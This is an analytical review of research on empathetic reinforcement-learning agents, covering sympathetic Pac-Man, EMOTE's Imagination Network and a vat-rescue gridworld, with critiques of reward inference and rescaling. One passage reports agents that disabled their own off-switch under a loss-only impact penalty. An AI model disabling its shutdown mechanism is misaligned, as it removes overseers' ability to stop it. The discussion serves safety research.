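The strangest number in the table is the ghost's reward for a step in which nothing happens. At −257, it is nearly as bad as the reward for being harmed, and in the small maze it is worse. Taken literally, the small-maze numbers mean that the ghost would rather be harmed than have an uneventful turn. The ghost's rule is to chase Pac-Man or wander, and neither behavior suggests such a large penalty for ordinary steps.

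The method of inference is a likely explanation. As *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains, adding the same amount to the scores of all the actions in a state doesn't change the predicted behaviour. Scores of 3 and 1 predict an approach 88% of the time, and so do −17 and −19. But the inferred reward changes. If we subtract 20 from every score in the earlier example, the reward for the ghost's move goes from 3 − 0.9 × 2 = 1.2 to −17 − 0.9 × (−18) = −0.8. Every other step also loses 2 points. We can't determine from the ghost's moves alone which version is right, so a step penalty can come just from the level at which the scores happened to settle. Rescaling then enlarges it along with everything else. In *EMOTE*, Senadeera, George and colleagues (2023) tried the framework in new games and attributed a similar distortion to the rescaling.

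This ambiguity does less damage when β is fixed. Adding an amount to the scores in one state raises the inferred reward for leaving that state and lowers the reward for entering it. After discounting, these changes cancel except at the beginning and end of the game. If β is 0.3 when the agent enters the state and 0.7 when it leaves, the agent multiplies the two changes by different numbers and they no longer cancel. Fitting the reward to just five events also keeps the changes from cancelling exactly, whether or not β is fixed.

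To avoid this problem, economists who study choices over time routinely fix one reward in advance, usually by setting the reward for doing nothing to zero, and measure the others relative to it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* extends this idea to other reference values, such as a known average reward in each state. For the ghost, the researchers could have fixed the reward for an uneventful step at zero or −1. Either value would still have been an assumption about the ghost, but a far more believable one than −257.

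The step penalty also affects how the −198 for harming the ghost compares with Pac-Man's other options. At equal weights, an uneventful step counts as −129 and harming the ghost as −120, so the harmful move is slightly better. With c = 1 and β in its intended range, an uneventful step counts as anything from −70 to −188, and harming the ghost at β = 0.27 is worse than any of these. The changing weight therefore helps deter harm in the tiny maze, though part of its effect is to correct for a badly estimated reward. Senadeera and colleagues found that changing c made little difference to Pac-Man's behaviour except at c = 0, where the weights are always equal, and this comparison gives one reason to expect that exception.

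### Why did the sympathetic Pac-Man win more?

The sympathetic Pac-Man won more often than the selfish one and scored higher even on the selfish one's own reward. Senadeera and colleagues suspect that its strategy was easier to learn. A selfish Pac-Man has to flee the ghost at some times and hunt it at others, while a sympathetic one can stay out of its way.

That may be right, but the step penalty suggests another explanation. For a selfish Pac-Man, eating a pellet is 11 points better than an uneventful step. For a sympathetic one at equal weights, it is about 120 points better, because eating a pellet avoids the large penalty for an uneventful step. This gives the agent a strong reason to clear the maze quickly, which is how it wins. It also has a reason to end the game by dying, since four uneventful steps at −129 lose more than the 426 points for death, but the high win rates suggest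 that it seldom did so. If this is what happened, some of the extra wins came from an error in the ghost's inferred reward rather than from sympathy. Retraining the agent with the step reward fixed at −1 would test this.

On either explanation, the selfish Pac-Man had not learned to play as well as it could. It was the only one trained purely to collect its own reward, and it could have earned more by copying the sympathetic Pac-Man's strategy. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a well-trained agent could be considerate without losing reward, or how much it would lose.

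### A weight outside its range

At c = 1, a ρ between −1 and 1 can only produce a β between 0.27 and 0.73, so the reported average of 0.86 for getting killed is outside the possible range. The next table compares that range with the averages from the last 100 training games in the tiny maze.

| c | Possible range of β | Harming the ghost | Getting killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.38 to 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.72 |
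| 1 | 0.27 to 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.05 to 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.01 to 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.99 |

An average of 0.86 at c = 1 corresponds to a ρ of about 1.8, so the gap after the fatal move was nearly twice the largest gap the agent had predicted for any available move. Senadeera and colleagues say that ρ stays within its range only if the prediction network is well trained, and here it evidently wasn't. A Pac-Man that wins most of its games seldom dies, so the network has few deaths to learn from. The error happened to make Pac-Man more protective of itself, which was the intended direction. In another game, the same kind of error could make an agent ignore the other party just when it should pay attention. The researchers report in an appendix that their method tolerates some errors in these predictions, but because ρ can leave its range, c isn't a firm limit on how selfish the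 agent may become.

The numerator is also a problem. There the agent subtracts its own prospects from the ghost's, but the ghost's prospects come from scores whose level is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 to every score leaves the predictions unchanged but makes the ghost appear better off than Pac-Man almost everywhere, which raises β. Subtracting 1,000 makes Pac-Man sympathetic almost everywhere.

The scores may also be on a different scale from Pac-Man's own Q-values. Scores need to differ by only a few points to give confident predictions, while the Q-values can run into the hundreds. Senadeera and colleagues state that they assume the two agents' rewards are in a comparable range. They rescale the ghost's reward, but their formula for ρ uses the scores without rescaling them. If the scores stay small, ρ depends mostly on how well Pac-Man is doing, so Pac-Man is selfish when it is in trouble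 and generous when it is doing well, regardless of how the ghost is doing. The low β for harming the ghost and the high β for getting killed would fit this explanation as well as the intended one.

### Opening the door

In the assistive games, two agents collect pellets of their own colours in a gridworld with a closed door. Only the learning agent can open the door, for a one-time penalty of 1 point. It earns 10 points for each of its pellets and 5 for collecting them all, and it loses a point per move. It doesn't need anything from the other agent, so it has no selfish reason to open the door. A game ends when the learning agent eats its last pellet or the two agents have made a total of 1,000 moves. Each agent sees only the five-by-five area around it, both agents' positions, and whether the door is open.

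In Gridworld 1, the independent agent is locked behind the door and can't reach any pellets. In Gridworld 2, it can move freely, but one of its pellets is behind the door. The method inferred quite different rewards for the agent in the two layouts.

| Event | Learning agent's own reward | Other's inferred reward, Gridworld 1 | Other's inferred reward, Gridworld 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other eats a pellet | 0 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
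| The learning agent eats a pellet | 10 | −1.7 | −3.3 |
| Open door | −1 | 10.8 | −2.3 |
| Step | −1 | −1.9 | −4.2 |

In Gridworld 1 the learning agent collected its own pellets and also opened the door for the other agent. At c = 1, β averaged 0.29 for opening the door, so the act was worth 0.29 × (−1) + 0.71 × 10.8, or about 7.4 points. Any fixed β below about 0.92 would also have made it worthwhile. The inferred reward assigns the door nine times the value of a pellet, although the door is useful only because it leads to pellets, so an agent with these weights would open a door to an empty room just as readily.

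In Gridworld 2 the learning agent won about as often but opened the door a little less. Senadeera and colleagues attribute this to delay. The other agent may be anywhere when the door opens and can take a long time to reach the pellet behind it, so the method doesn't connect the benefit with the door and instead infers a negative reward for the open door. At β = 0.57, opening the door is worth about −1.6 points, and the inferred penalty recurs for as long as the door stays open. The learning agent opens the door only because the other agent's pellets have a positive inferred reward and it can expect the other agent to eat one more pellet. Agents with some fixed weights opened the door more often in these games but won less.

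The value β = 0.57 doesn't fit the researchers' description of the weight for opening the door, which they say is below 0.5 and falls as c grows. That holds in Gridworld 1, where the weight falls from 0.39 at c = 0.5 to 0.02 at c = 5. In Gridworld 2, it is 0.56 at c = 0.5, 0.57 at c = 1, 0.11 at c = 3 and 0.01 at c = 5. At the recommended setting, then, the agent gave slightly more weight to itself when the other agent needed its help. Changing c cannot change the sign of ρ, so it cannot by itself move β across 0.5. The agents trained with different values of c must therefore have ended up with different estimates of who was better off once the door was open.

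As c grew, the learning agent opened the door more often and won less. Senadeera and colleagues attribute this in Gridworld 2 to the negative reward they inferred for the learning agent's own pellets. Eating one is worth 10β − 3.3(1 − β), which is negative when β is below about 0.25. At c = 1, the lowest possible β is 0.27 if the range holds, so the agent still gains a little from its own pellets even at that value. From about c = 1.1 upwards, eating them can produce a net loss, which gives the agent a reason to leave its task unfinished. In Gridworld 1, the inferred penalty is smaller, and a net loss becomes possible at about c = 1.8.

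This weakens the argument that c is easier to choose than β. Senadeera and colleagues recommend c = 1 as a rule of thumb because it worked well in their games, and they argue that c only adjusts how strongly the agent reacts to the inferred rewards. But in Gridworld 2, c = 1 is just below the point where the learner can begin to stop doing its job because of a doubtful inference that the other agent dislikes seeing it eat. A designer would have to know the inferred rewards to see how close that point was.

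The framework also assumes that both agents care about the same short list of events, even if they value them differently. It handles only one other agent at a time. Senadeera expects people to have far more preferences than such a list can hold, and to act less predictably than a program with a fixed rule. Someone who wanted quiet, for example, could not show it in a game whose only events are pellets, doors, steps and wins.

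## Estimating what the other values from one's own values: EMOTE

The sympathetic Pac-Man inferred the ghost's reward only from its moves, so the inferred reward had an arbitrary scale. But a learning agent can also use its own Q-function, trained on real rewards, to estimate what another agent gains or loses. Bussmann and colleagues tried this in 2019 by having a robot estimate its own prospects in the other's position. EMOTE, which Senadeera and colleagues described in a 2023 preprint and published in 2024, extended the idea to agents that want different things. *Artificial Empathy* (2026), a newer, similar project, is inspired by simulation theory in cognition science, which holds that people predict others by applying their own decision-making to the other's situation, without a separate theory of how minds work.

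### Changing places with the cat

The 2019 method, *empathic deep Q-learning*, uses two neural networks. One learns an ordinary selfish Q-function. After each move, the program constructs the state in which the robot and the other agent have changed places, and the selfish Q-function estimates how well the robot would do there. The second network, which chooses the robot's actions, learns to predict

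β × (own reward + γ × best Q in the next state) + (1 − β) × γ × best Q after changing places

In the room with the cat, whichever agent is above or to the right in a collision harms the other. A robot that the cat has hit from above learns that the square below the cat is bad. When the robot is above the cat, swapping their places puts the robot in that bad square, so the second network gives being above the cat a lower value. The robot can therefore learn to spare the cat without a penalty for harming it. Bussmann and colleagues also reduced the harm by training an ordinary robot with a penalty of 100 points for each harmed cat, but someone had to devise that penalty beforehand.

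In their other experiment, a robot shared a room and nine batteries with a "human", a program that moved at random. An agent's first battery was worth 1 point and each further one 0.1 less. The researchers measured fairness as

equality = 2 × the smaller total / the sum of both totals

If the robot takes seven batteries and leaves two, the totals are 4.9 and 1.9 and the equality is 0.56. A split of five and four gives totals of 4.0 and 3.4 and an equality of 0.92. The robot can see how many batteries each agent has, so when it imagines itself in the place of a human who has few, it estimates that the next battery is worth more to the human. Robots with a lower β collected fewer batteries. Equality was highest at β = 0.5, while a fully selfish robot hoarded batteries and a robot with β = 0.25 ended up with fewer than the human.

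Both experiments suit the method because the same things benefit or harm both parties. Bussmann and colleagues describe a case where this isn't true. A robot may earn a reward for plugging itself into a wall socket, but a cat would gain nothing from the socket. Suppose the robot wants green pellets and the other agent wants red ones. The robot would still value only green if it imagined itself in the other's place. It would therefore leave green pellets for an agent that has no use for them and walk over the red ones. The robot would give up part of its own reward without helping anyone, and lowering β would make this worse.

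The researchers suggest projecting only negative rewards, such as those for physical harm, which different agents are more likely to share. They also suggest letting the other agent signal when it has suffered a large loss. In 2022, Senadeera similarly planned to separate rewards that both agents share from those specific to one agent's task. EMOTE instead keeps the whole Q-function and changes its input image.

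### Redrawing what the other sees

Senadeera and colleagues explain the idea with someone who loves chocolate and dislikes liquorice. A stranger's enjoyment of liquorice means little to this person, but they can judge how strong it is by imagining that the liquorice is chocolate. EMOTE assumes that the two agents are *analogous*, meaning that for everything one of them values, the other values something about as much.

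A neural network called the *Imagination Network* takes the state as the independent agent sees it and redraws it. A copy of the learning agent's Q-function then scores the possible actions in the redrawn state. Training adjusts the Imagination Network until the action the independent agent took gets the highest score. These scores serve as the independent agent's Q-values, and the subtraction used in the Pac-Man experiments turns them into rewards. The Q-function itself learns only from the learning agent's own rewards, and the program updates the copy every few games.

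The Imagination Network learns by reducing a loss with two parts:

loss = (1 − δ) × action error + δ × amount of redrawing

The action error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the learning agent would have taken the observed action in the redrawn state. The program turns the Q-values into probabilities the same way it does the ghost's scores. The amount of redrawing is the sum of the absolute differences between the original and redrawn states. The designer chooses δ, between 0 and 1, with lower values favouring predicting the action and higher values favouring keeping the state unchanged.

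In the paper's example, Agent 1 wants green pellets and Agent 2 wants red. Agent 2 has a red pellet to its left and a green one below it, and it goes left. We use invented numbers to illustrate what the network does with this example. Agent 1 earns 10 points for a green pellet and loses 1 for any other move, and γ is 0.9. From Agent 2's position, Agent 1 would value going down at 10 and going left at −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2. We consider only these two moves and count each changed cell as 1.

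| Redrawn picture | Probability that Agent 1 goes left | Action error | Cells changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2% | 3.82 | 0 |
| Red pellet becomes green | 50% | 0.69 | 1 |
| The pellets swap colours | 98% | 0.02 | 2 |

Swapping the colours gives the lowest loss if δ is below about 0.40. Changing only one pellet is best if δ is between about 0.40 and 0.76, and changing nothing is best above that.

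The inferred reward depends on the choice of picture. With the colours swapped, going left is worth 10 and leaves nothing more to collect, so Agent 1 infers that the red pellet was worth 10 points to Agent 2. With the picture unchanged, going left is worth 6.2 and the next state is worth 8, so the inferred reward is 6.2 − 0.9 × 8 = −1, the same as for any step. Here EMOTE makes the same mistake as the 2019 method and treats red pellets as worthless to an agent that wants them.

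Senadeera and colleagues warn that as δ approaches 1, the inferred rewards approach the learning agent's own, but they got better results with high values of δ because these made the network reproduce the walls and floor correctly. In one game they kept δ at 1 until the network could copy the state almost perfectly, and only then let it alter the state. The thresholds above depend on how a program encodes the cells, so they don't carry over to their games.

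### Four games with doors and buttons

The researchers used EMOTE to estimate the other agent's rewards and Q-values in their earlier sympathy framework, and compared it with the framework's original method. All the agents were programs. The learning agent's task was again to collect its own pellets.

Assistive 1 resembles Gridworld 1, with the independent agent behind a door, and Assistive 2 resembles Gridworld 2, with one of that agent's pellets behind the door. In both Assistive environments, however, the learning agent opens the door by stepping on a button.

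In the adversarial games, the independent agent can at first harm the learning agent, which costs the learning agent 50 points and ends the game. If the learning agent steps on a button, this reverses the danger for a limited time, and the learning agent can earn 10 points by harming the independent agent. The learning agent also gets 20 points for each pellet and 30 more for collecting them all. In Adversarial 1, both agents collect pellets. In Adversarial 2, the independent agent only tries to harm the learning agent.

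EMOTE came in two versions, one that redraws the state cell by cell and one that redraws it as a whole. The last column shows a version with hand-written redrawing rules, which swap the pellet colours and hide the button.

| Game and rate | Selfish | Original sympathy method | EMOTE, cell by cell | EMOTE, whole image | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive 1: door opened | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
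| Assistive 1: won | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Assistive 2: door opened | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Assistive 2: won | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Adversarial 1: harmed the other | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Adversarial 1: won | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Adversarial 2: harmed the other | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Adversarial 2: won | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

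EMOTE's clearest successes are in Assistive 2, where it opened the door more than twice as often as the original method, and in Adversarial 1, where it did roughly half as much harm or less and won more games. The margins of error are wide, up to 0.15 either way, so the ranges for the original method and the cell-by-cell version overlap in both games. In Assistive 1 the original method worked almost perfectly, and the whole-image version did worse. In Adversarial 2 EMOTE harmed the other agent about as often as the original method did. It won more games than that method but over a third fewer than the selfish agent, whose win rate was 0.73.

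### Why the older method harmed as often as a selfish agent

In Adversarial 1, the original sympathy method had a harm rate of 0.45, compared with 0.50 for the selfish agent. It failed to infer that being harmed was bad for the other agent. It also inferred too small a reward for the other agent eating a pellet, and large penalties for taking a step and pressing the button. Senadeera and colleagues attribute this to the rescaling of the two agents' rewards to equal totals.

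An invented example shows how this can go wrong. The sizes of the learning agent's rewards add up to 80, and it earns 10 for harming the other. It infers that the other loses 4 points when harmed, gains 2 from a pellet and loses 34 per step. The sizes of these add up to 40, so the program doubles them to match, and the harm counts as −8. At equal weights, harming the other is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−8) = 1, so the agent does it. If the inferred loss per step were 2 instead of 34, the total would be 8 and the program would multiply everything by ten. The harm would then count as −40, and harming the other would be worth −15. The other agent dislikes being harmed just as much in both cases, but in the first, an error about steps makes up most of the total, so the program scales the harm up less.

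Rescaling can't be the whole explanation, though. It multiplies all the other's rewards by the same positive number, so it can shrink a negative reward but can't make it zero or positive. If the method found no negative reward for being harmed, the mistake must have come earlier, when it inferred the rewards from the moves.

Watching the other agent for longer would not necessarily help. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that several rewards usually fit the behaviour even with unlimited data. This ambiguity is harmless if those rewards would all lead to the same result.

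EMOTE avoids the original method's drifting scores because its scores come from a Q-function that the agent trained on real rewards. In the adversarial games, it inferred a strong negative reward for being harmed, close to what the learning agent receives when killed. In the assistive games, its estimate for a step was close to the learning agent's own −1. Its estimates were also similar in both layouts, whereas the original method had inferred a large positive reward for the button press in Assistive 1 and a slightly negative one in Assistive 2.

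Senadeera and colleagues also say that EMOTE infers a unique reward, since each Q-function corresponds to exactly one. That is true for any one redrawn picture, but different pictures can explain the same move. In the pellet example, either turning the red pellet green or erasing the green pellet changes one cell and leaves Agent 1 equally likely to go left or down. The first picture implies that Agent 2 gained 10 points by going left, and the second implies that it lost 1. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists this kind of ambiguity separately from the problem of scale. A lower δ would settle this case in favour of swapping the colours, but in general more than one picture could still fit. EMOTE's two versions did infer rewards of different sizes for the other agent's pellets.

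### Whose unit?

Even with the right picture, EMOTE assumes that a pellet matters as much to the other agent as to the learning agent. If the designer raises the learning agent's reward for a pellet from 10 to 20, the estimate of its value to the other agent doubles too, although that agent hasn't changed.

Economists have the same problem when they add up different people's welfare. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, argue that such a sum makes sense only if everyone's utility is in a common unit defined without reference to anybody's preferences. In the simplest case, the unit is one more of some good that adds the same amount to a person's utility whatever else they have. Caradonna and Raines show that some groups have no common unit and others have several, and that the choice of unit can change which outcome is best for the group. Choosing a unit then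 takes a further economic or moral judgement. EMOTE's unit is the learning agent's reward for the analogous thing, so it does not meet their standard.

Another option is to rescale each party's rewards so that its worst possible policy scores 0 and its best scores 1, as Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia describe in *Policy Aggregation* (2024). The scale the designer chose for the rewards then doesn't matter, so a party can't gain influence by having larger numbers. But someone who hardly cares what the robot does gets the same range as someone whose safety depends on it. EMOTE handles that case better if the robot knows the danger from its own experience, because the robot can then count the threat to the other as heavily as a threat to itself.

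### When the two have little in common

The researchers define the *degree of analogy* as the share of features that have a counterpart for the other agent. It is high in Adversarial 1, where both agents want pellets and can be harmed, and low in Adversarial 2, where they share only the ability to harm each other. This one similarity was enough for EMOTE to infer that the other agent disliked being harmed. Senadeera and colleagues expect the method to suit football players on opposing teams, or two cleaning robots, one that vacuums and one that mops.

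The EMOTE paper also describes two kinds of case where the method would fail. If the independent agent has richer goals than the learning agent, the estimate can only be crude, because the learning agent's Q-function has no values for the goals that only the independent agent has. And if one agent collects items while the other explores, the Imagination Network may be unable to redraw anything in one agent's task as an equivalent in the other's. For example, a household robot that values a charged battery and a clean floor would have to express a person's wish for privacy in terms of those two things.

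The learning agent also needs relevant experience, because one that has never been harmed has no reliable Q-value for harm to use when estimating the other's values. Bussmann and colleagues suggested rewarding their robot for visiting the kinds of states it would meet in the other's place. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* estimates the other's situation with Q-functions that the agent learned from random rewards, so the estimate doesn't rely on the agent's own task.

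EMOTE needs a separate Imagination Network for every independent agent. Senadeera and colleagues tested it with two such agents in a game where the learning agent could destroy the others' pellets by walking over them. The learning agent trained on a fixed mixture of its own reward and the sum of the other two agents' rewards. A selfish agent destroyed an average of 2.38 of the first agent's pellets and 1.66 of the second's. The whole-image version of EMOTE reduced this to 1.75 and 1.08, the same as the hand-written rules. The cell-by-cell version destroyed 1.88 and 1.25, about the same as the 1.87 and 1.33 for the inference method behind the sympathy framework, but it won 93% of games to that method's 87%. Another older method, relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, did about as well as the cell-by-cell version on both measures. In this game, EMOTE's estimates were more plausible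 but didn't always lead to more considerate behaviour.

Two networks are manageable, but a robot in a hospital corridor would need one for each person it met, and enough observations of that person to train it. Senadeera and colleagues suggest that a single network might learn several people's transformations. The robot would also have to know what each person sees, because the Imagination Network starts from the other's view. Robots can share their sensor readings with each other, but the robot would have to reconstruct a person's view.

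### Can people check the picture?

The researchers present the redrawn state as a way to check what the learning agent has inferred, by comparing it with the original. In most of the redrawn states, the independent agent's pellets took on the colour of the learning agent's, and the learning agent's pellets turned into floor, which correctly indicates which pellets each agent wants.

The adversarial games are a harder test because the button's status is a number that indicates which agent can currently harm the other. When the true status in Adversarial 1 was 0, meaning the independent agent was dangerous, EMOTE converted it to about 0.76 or 0.79, depending on the version. When the true status was 1, EMOTE converted it to 0.24 or 0.22. The networks had learned that the independent agent flees when the status is 1, as the learning agent does when it is 0. But the real status is never 0.76,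 so the Q-function has to score states that did not occur in training.

The pictures are also easy to misread. In Assistive 1, the button, which the independent agent can't use, sometimes became one of that agent's own pellets. This means that the independent agent doesn't value the button, because the scores come from the learning agent, which doesn't care about the other's pellets. A reader would naturally conclude that the independent agent does value it.

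In Assistive 2 the network sometimes drew the button as one of the learning agent's pellets, as if the independent agent valued it. In fact, that agent was heading for the door behind the button. The mistake may still have been useful, because it gives the learning agent a reason to press the button. Under the hand-written rules, which hide the button, the door opened only half as often. Senadeera and colleagues instead attribute this difference to the learning agent having seen far more floor than pellets of the other colour. Its Q-function is therefore more accurate when the network draws floor, whereas the hand-written rules always swap the colours.

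They report no trial in which people used the pictures to catch a wrong inference. Such a trial would also have to include the sizes of the inferred rewards. A red pellet redrawn as green means the learning agent thinks the other agent wants it, but the picture would be the same whether the other agent wanted it a little or a lot.

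## Rescue, damage and the agent's own goal: the trapped person in the vat

In a well-known Chinese story, a child falls into a huge vat of water and the other children run away. Sima Guang, who later became an eleventh-century historian and statesman, smashes the vat with a rock, and the water runs out. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, by Haibo Tong, Enmeng Lu and colleagues, turns the story into a gridworld. In the earlier games, an agent could help somebody by giving up a few points or steps. Here it must also destroy something, so it has to weigh the rescue against both the damage and its own task.

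The room measures seven cells by five. The agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 for every step. It can move, wait or smash, and one smash breaks every vat in the four adjoining cells. The agent can walk into a vat, but it then stays there until the game ends. In four of the six layouts, a motionless simulated person sits in a vat and can get out only if the agent breaks it. No real people took part. The agent's points don't change when it breaks a vat or frees the person, so any incentive to avoid damage or rescue the person has to come from something other than those points.

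### Thirty imaginary tasks

EMOTE estimated another agent's interests from the Q-function for the learning agent's own task. That wouldn't help here, because the agent's task gives value only to reaching the goal. Tong and colleagues instead gave the agent 30 imaginary tasks, each with random rewards between 0 and 1. They took the idea from *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), which used random tasks to discourage damage. A drop in the agent's ability to do arbitrary tasks is a sign of damage, even if nobody has told the agent what counts as damage. In one of their tests, five random tasks were enough.

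The agent never carries out the imaginary tasks. It learns a Q-function for each from the moves it makes anyway, using the rule

new Qᵢ(s, a) = the larger of the old Qᵢ(s, a) and Rᵢ(s, a) + γ × the best Qᵢ in the next state

where Rᵢ is the random reward for task i. Ordinary Q-learning can lower an estimate as well as raise it, while this rule can only raise it. That works in a game without chance, provided the estimates start low. Where luck matters, the agent would remember the best result it ever had and expect it again.

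Two terms come out of these Q-functions:

damage penalty = average over all tasks of the amount by which Qᵢ(s, a) falls below Qᵢ(s, wait), or 0 if it doesn't

rescue incentive = average over all tasks of Qᵢ(s_other, a) − Qᵢ(s_other, wait)

Here s_other is the situation from the other's position. In the second formula, a has to mean the learning agent's action, and Qᵢ has to score the position that action leaves the person in. If a were the person's own action, the formula wouldn't reward a rescue, because the person can't get free by smashing from inside the vat.

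The agent then trains on

total reward = (own reward − α × damage penalty + β × rescue incentive) / ((α + β)/2)

The designer fixes α and β. Dividing by their average rescales everything equally, so it doesn't affect which behaviour is best.

An invented example shows why rescuing a trapped person matters much more than keeping the vat whole. Suppose there are 15 cells to stand in and one vat. Each position can occur with the vat whole or broken, so a free agent can reach 30 states before anyone breaks the vat and 15 afterwards. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the highest of n rewards is n/(n + 1) on average. Ignoring travelling time, breaking the vat therefore lowers the best reward per step that a free agent can reach from 30/31 (0.97) to 15/16 (0.94). A person in the vat can reach only one state, with an average reward of 0.5, and breaking the vat raises this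 to 0.94. The trapped person gains 0.44 and a free agent loses 0.03.

The agent can learn to rescue people without any concept of water or drowning because it responds to a person's loss of options, much like the altruistic agents that Franzmeyer and colleagues rewarded for giving their leader more choices. For the same reason, the agent would also smash the vat if a child had climbed in to hide.

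The agent can learn how bad a vat is only by getting stuck in one. It acts entirely at random during the first 500 of its 10,000 training games, so it has many chances to enter a vat by accident. If vats trapped people but not the agent, its Q-functions would assign the inside of a vat the same value as any other cell, and it would have no reason to free anybody. It is easy to make vats trap the agent in a simulation, but a real robot would have to get stuck in the same ways as the people around it, and it could never experience some dangers, such as drowning.

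### Compared with doing nothing

Both terms compare the agent's action with what would follow if it waited for one step. Turner and colleagues preferred this to comparing with the starting state, which penalizes the agent for changes it didn't cause. They also rejected comparing with a world in which the agent had never acted, because that can lead the agent to undo a rescue. In their demonstration, the agent earned its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put it back on the belt to break, because the vase would have broken without the agent.

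The choice of reference point also matters for the person in the vat. Under the "no worse than before" rule, the agent would have no reason to free someone who was trapped from the start. If the agent's actions are instead compared with waiting, a rescue counts as a gain and walking past counts as zero.

However, the agent would gain nothing by preventing accidents, for example by putting a lid on an open vat beside a playing child. A Q-function calculates the value of each position as if the person in it will act perfectly from then on, and someone who acts perfectly never falls into a vat by accident.

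Tong and colleagues also changed the damage penalty. The original penalises any change in what the agent can achieve, including improvements, while theirs penalises only losses. Turner and colleagues counted both because an agent penalised only for losses disabled its own off-switch in their tests, although it avoided pushing a crate into a corner and bumping into a person. An agent that escapes being switched off can achieve more, so the penalty did not apply. An agent whose penalty looked only one step ahead also disabled the switch, because the effect of doing so came later. The penalty in the vat experiments counts only losses and looks only one step ahead, and none of the six layouts contains an off-switch.

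### The six layouts

The table shows results from the last 100 training games. The first number in each cell is the share of vats left intact, and the second, where there is one, is the share of people freed.

| Layout | Own reward only | With damage penalty | With rescue incentive | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BasicVatGoalEnv, nobody trapped | 0.038 | 0.995 | 0.007 | 0.992 |
| BasicHumanVatGoalEnv | 0.013, 0.987 | 0.997, 0.003 | 0.000, 1.000 | 0.002, 0.998 |
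| SideHumanVatGoalEnv | 1.000, 0.000 | 1.000, 0.000 | 0.002, 0.998 | 0.002, 0.998 |
| CShapeVatGoalEnv, nobody trapped | 0.499 | 0.666 | 0.497 | 0.666 |
| CShapeHumanVatGoalEnv | 0.502, 0.003 | 0.733, 0.002 | 0.498, 0.998 | 0.502, 0.995 |
| SmashAndDetourEnv | 0.973, 0.035 | 1.000, 0.000 | 0.561, 1.000 | 0.519, 0.997 |

SideHumanVatGoalEnv gives the clearest evidence of a deliberate rescue. The vat is off the agent's route, so a selfish agent never frees the person. With the rescue incentive, the agent detours to the vat, and the rescue rate rises from 0.000 to 0.998. Empathic deep Q-learning, which Tong and colleagues ran for comparison, did poorly when a rescue required a detour.

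In BasicHumanVatGoalEnv, the vat stands between the agent and its goal. A selfish agent frees the person in 98.7% of games, but only because breaking the vat is a short cut. Adding only the damage penalty cuts the rescue rate to 0.3%, because the agent now walks around the vat to avoid damaging it.

The claim that the agent also spares the other vats is less well supported. Tong and colleagues tested it in SmashAndDetourEnv, where one smash from the left of the trapped person breaks an empty vat as well as the occupied one, while a smash from above breaks only the occupied one. Their illustrated route shows the agent taking the longer way and smashing from above, and they conclude that it breaks only the vats with people inside.

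But the share of vats left intact was 0.519 with the damage penalty and 0.561 without it. The researchers give no margins of error, so the difference may be chance, but there is no sign that the penalty protected any vats. The averages also imply that the agent broke more than one vat per game on average. If there were only two vats, an agent that always freed the person could leave at most half of them intact, so a share of 0.561 means there were at least three. Breaking only the occupied vat would then leave at least two-thirds intact. With exactly three vats, the full method broke about 1.44 per game, although the rescue required breaking only one.

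In CShapeHumanVatGoalEnv, the share was again almost the same with the penalty (0.502) as without it (0.498). The penalty clearly helped only in layouts where nobody was trapped. Among these, it saved nearly every vat in BasicVatGoalEnv, but in CShapeVatGoalEnv the full method still broke a third. The illustrated route for that layout shows no broken vats, so it can't represent every game.

Tong and colleagues noticed that when a person was present, the rescue incentive alone did nearly as well as both terms together. They suggest that sparing vats may also be in other people's interests. Their method partly supports this, because it scores the person's position on the same imaginary tasks, so a broken vat removes some of the person's options too. The suggestion doesn't explain why the agent broke extra vats. One possible reason is that each further vat affects the measure less. With three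 vats in the invented calculation, breaking a second one lowers the best reward within reach only from 0.984 to 0.968, while the longer way round delays both the rescue and the goal.

### Who put the person first?

Tong and colleagues present the agent's priorities as rescue first, then avoiding damage, then its own goal, but they never wrote this order down as a rule. They tried several values of α and β between 1 and 20, mostly with the two equal, and the results hardly changed in most layouts. At α = β = 1, however, the agent could again break vats for a short cut when nobody was trapped. So the size of the weights determines how damage compares with the agent's own task, but over the range they tested, the order of rescue and damage seems to come mainly from how the method measures them. In the invented calculation, the agent would leave the person in the vat only if α were more than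 14 times β.

That margin depends on the game, though, because being stuck until the end is about the worst loss of options a person can suffer, and losing a vat is among the mildest. Suppose the agent could free the person only by wrecking a bridge, which would leave both of them on an island with three reachable states. The person's best reward would rise from 0.5 to 0.75, while the agent's would fall from 0.97 to 0.75. At equal weights, the rescue would score only slightly higher than leaving the person trapped, and raising α about 15% above β would reverse the choice. The method compares the two losses of options without any principle that people matter more than property, and the researchers chose a game in which the person's loss was much larger.

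They also decided that others count at all, by setting β above zero. With the damage penalty but no rescue incentive, the rescue rate never exceeded 0.003. This dependence is explicit in a related model from the same Beijing group. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms*, built agents that share another's negative emotions and get an internal reward for relieving them. Agents with higher empathy levels made more altruistic choices.

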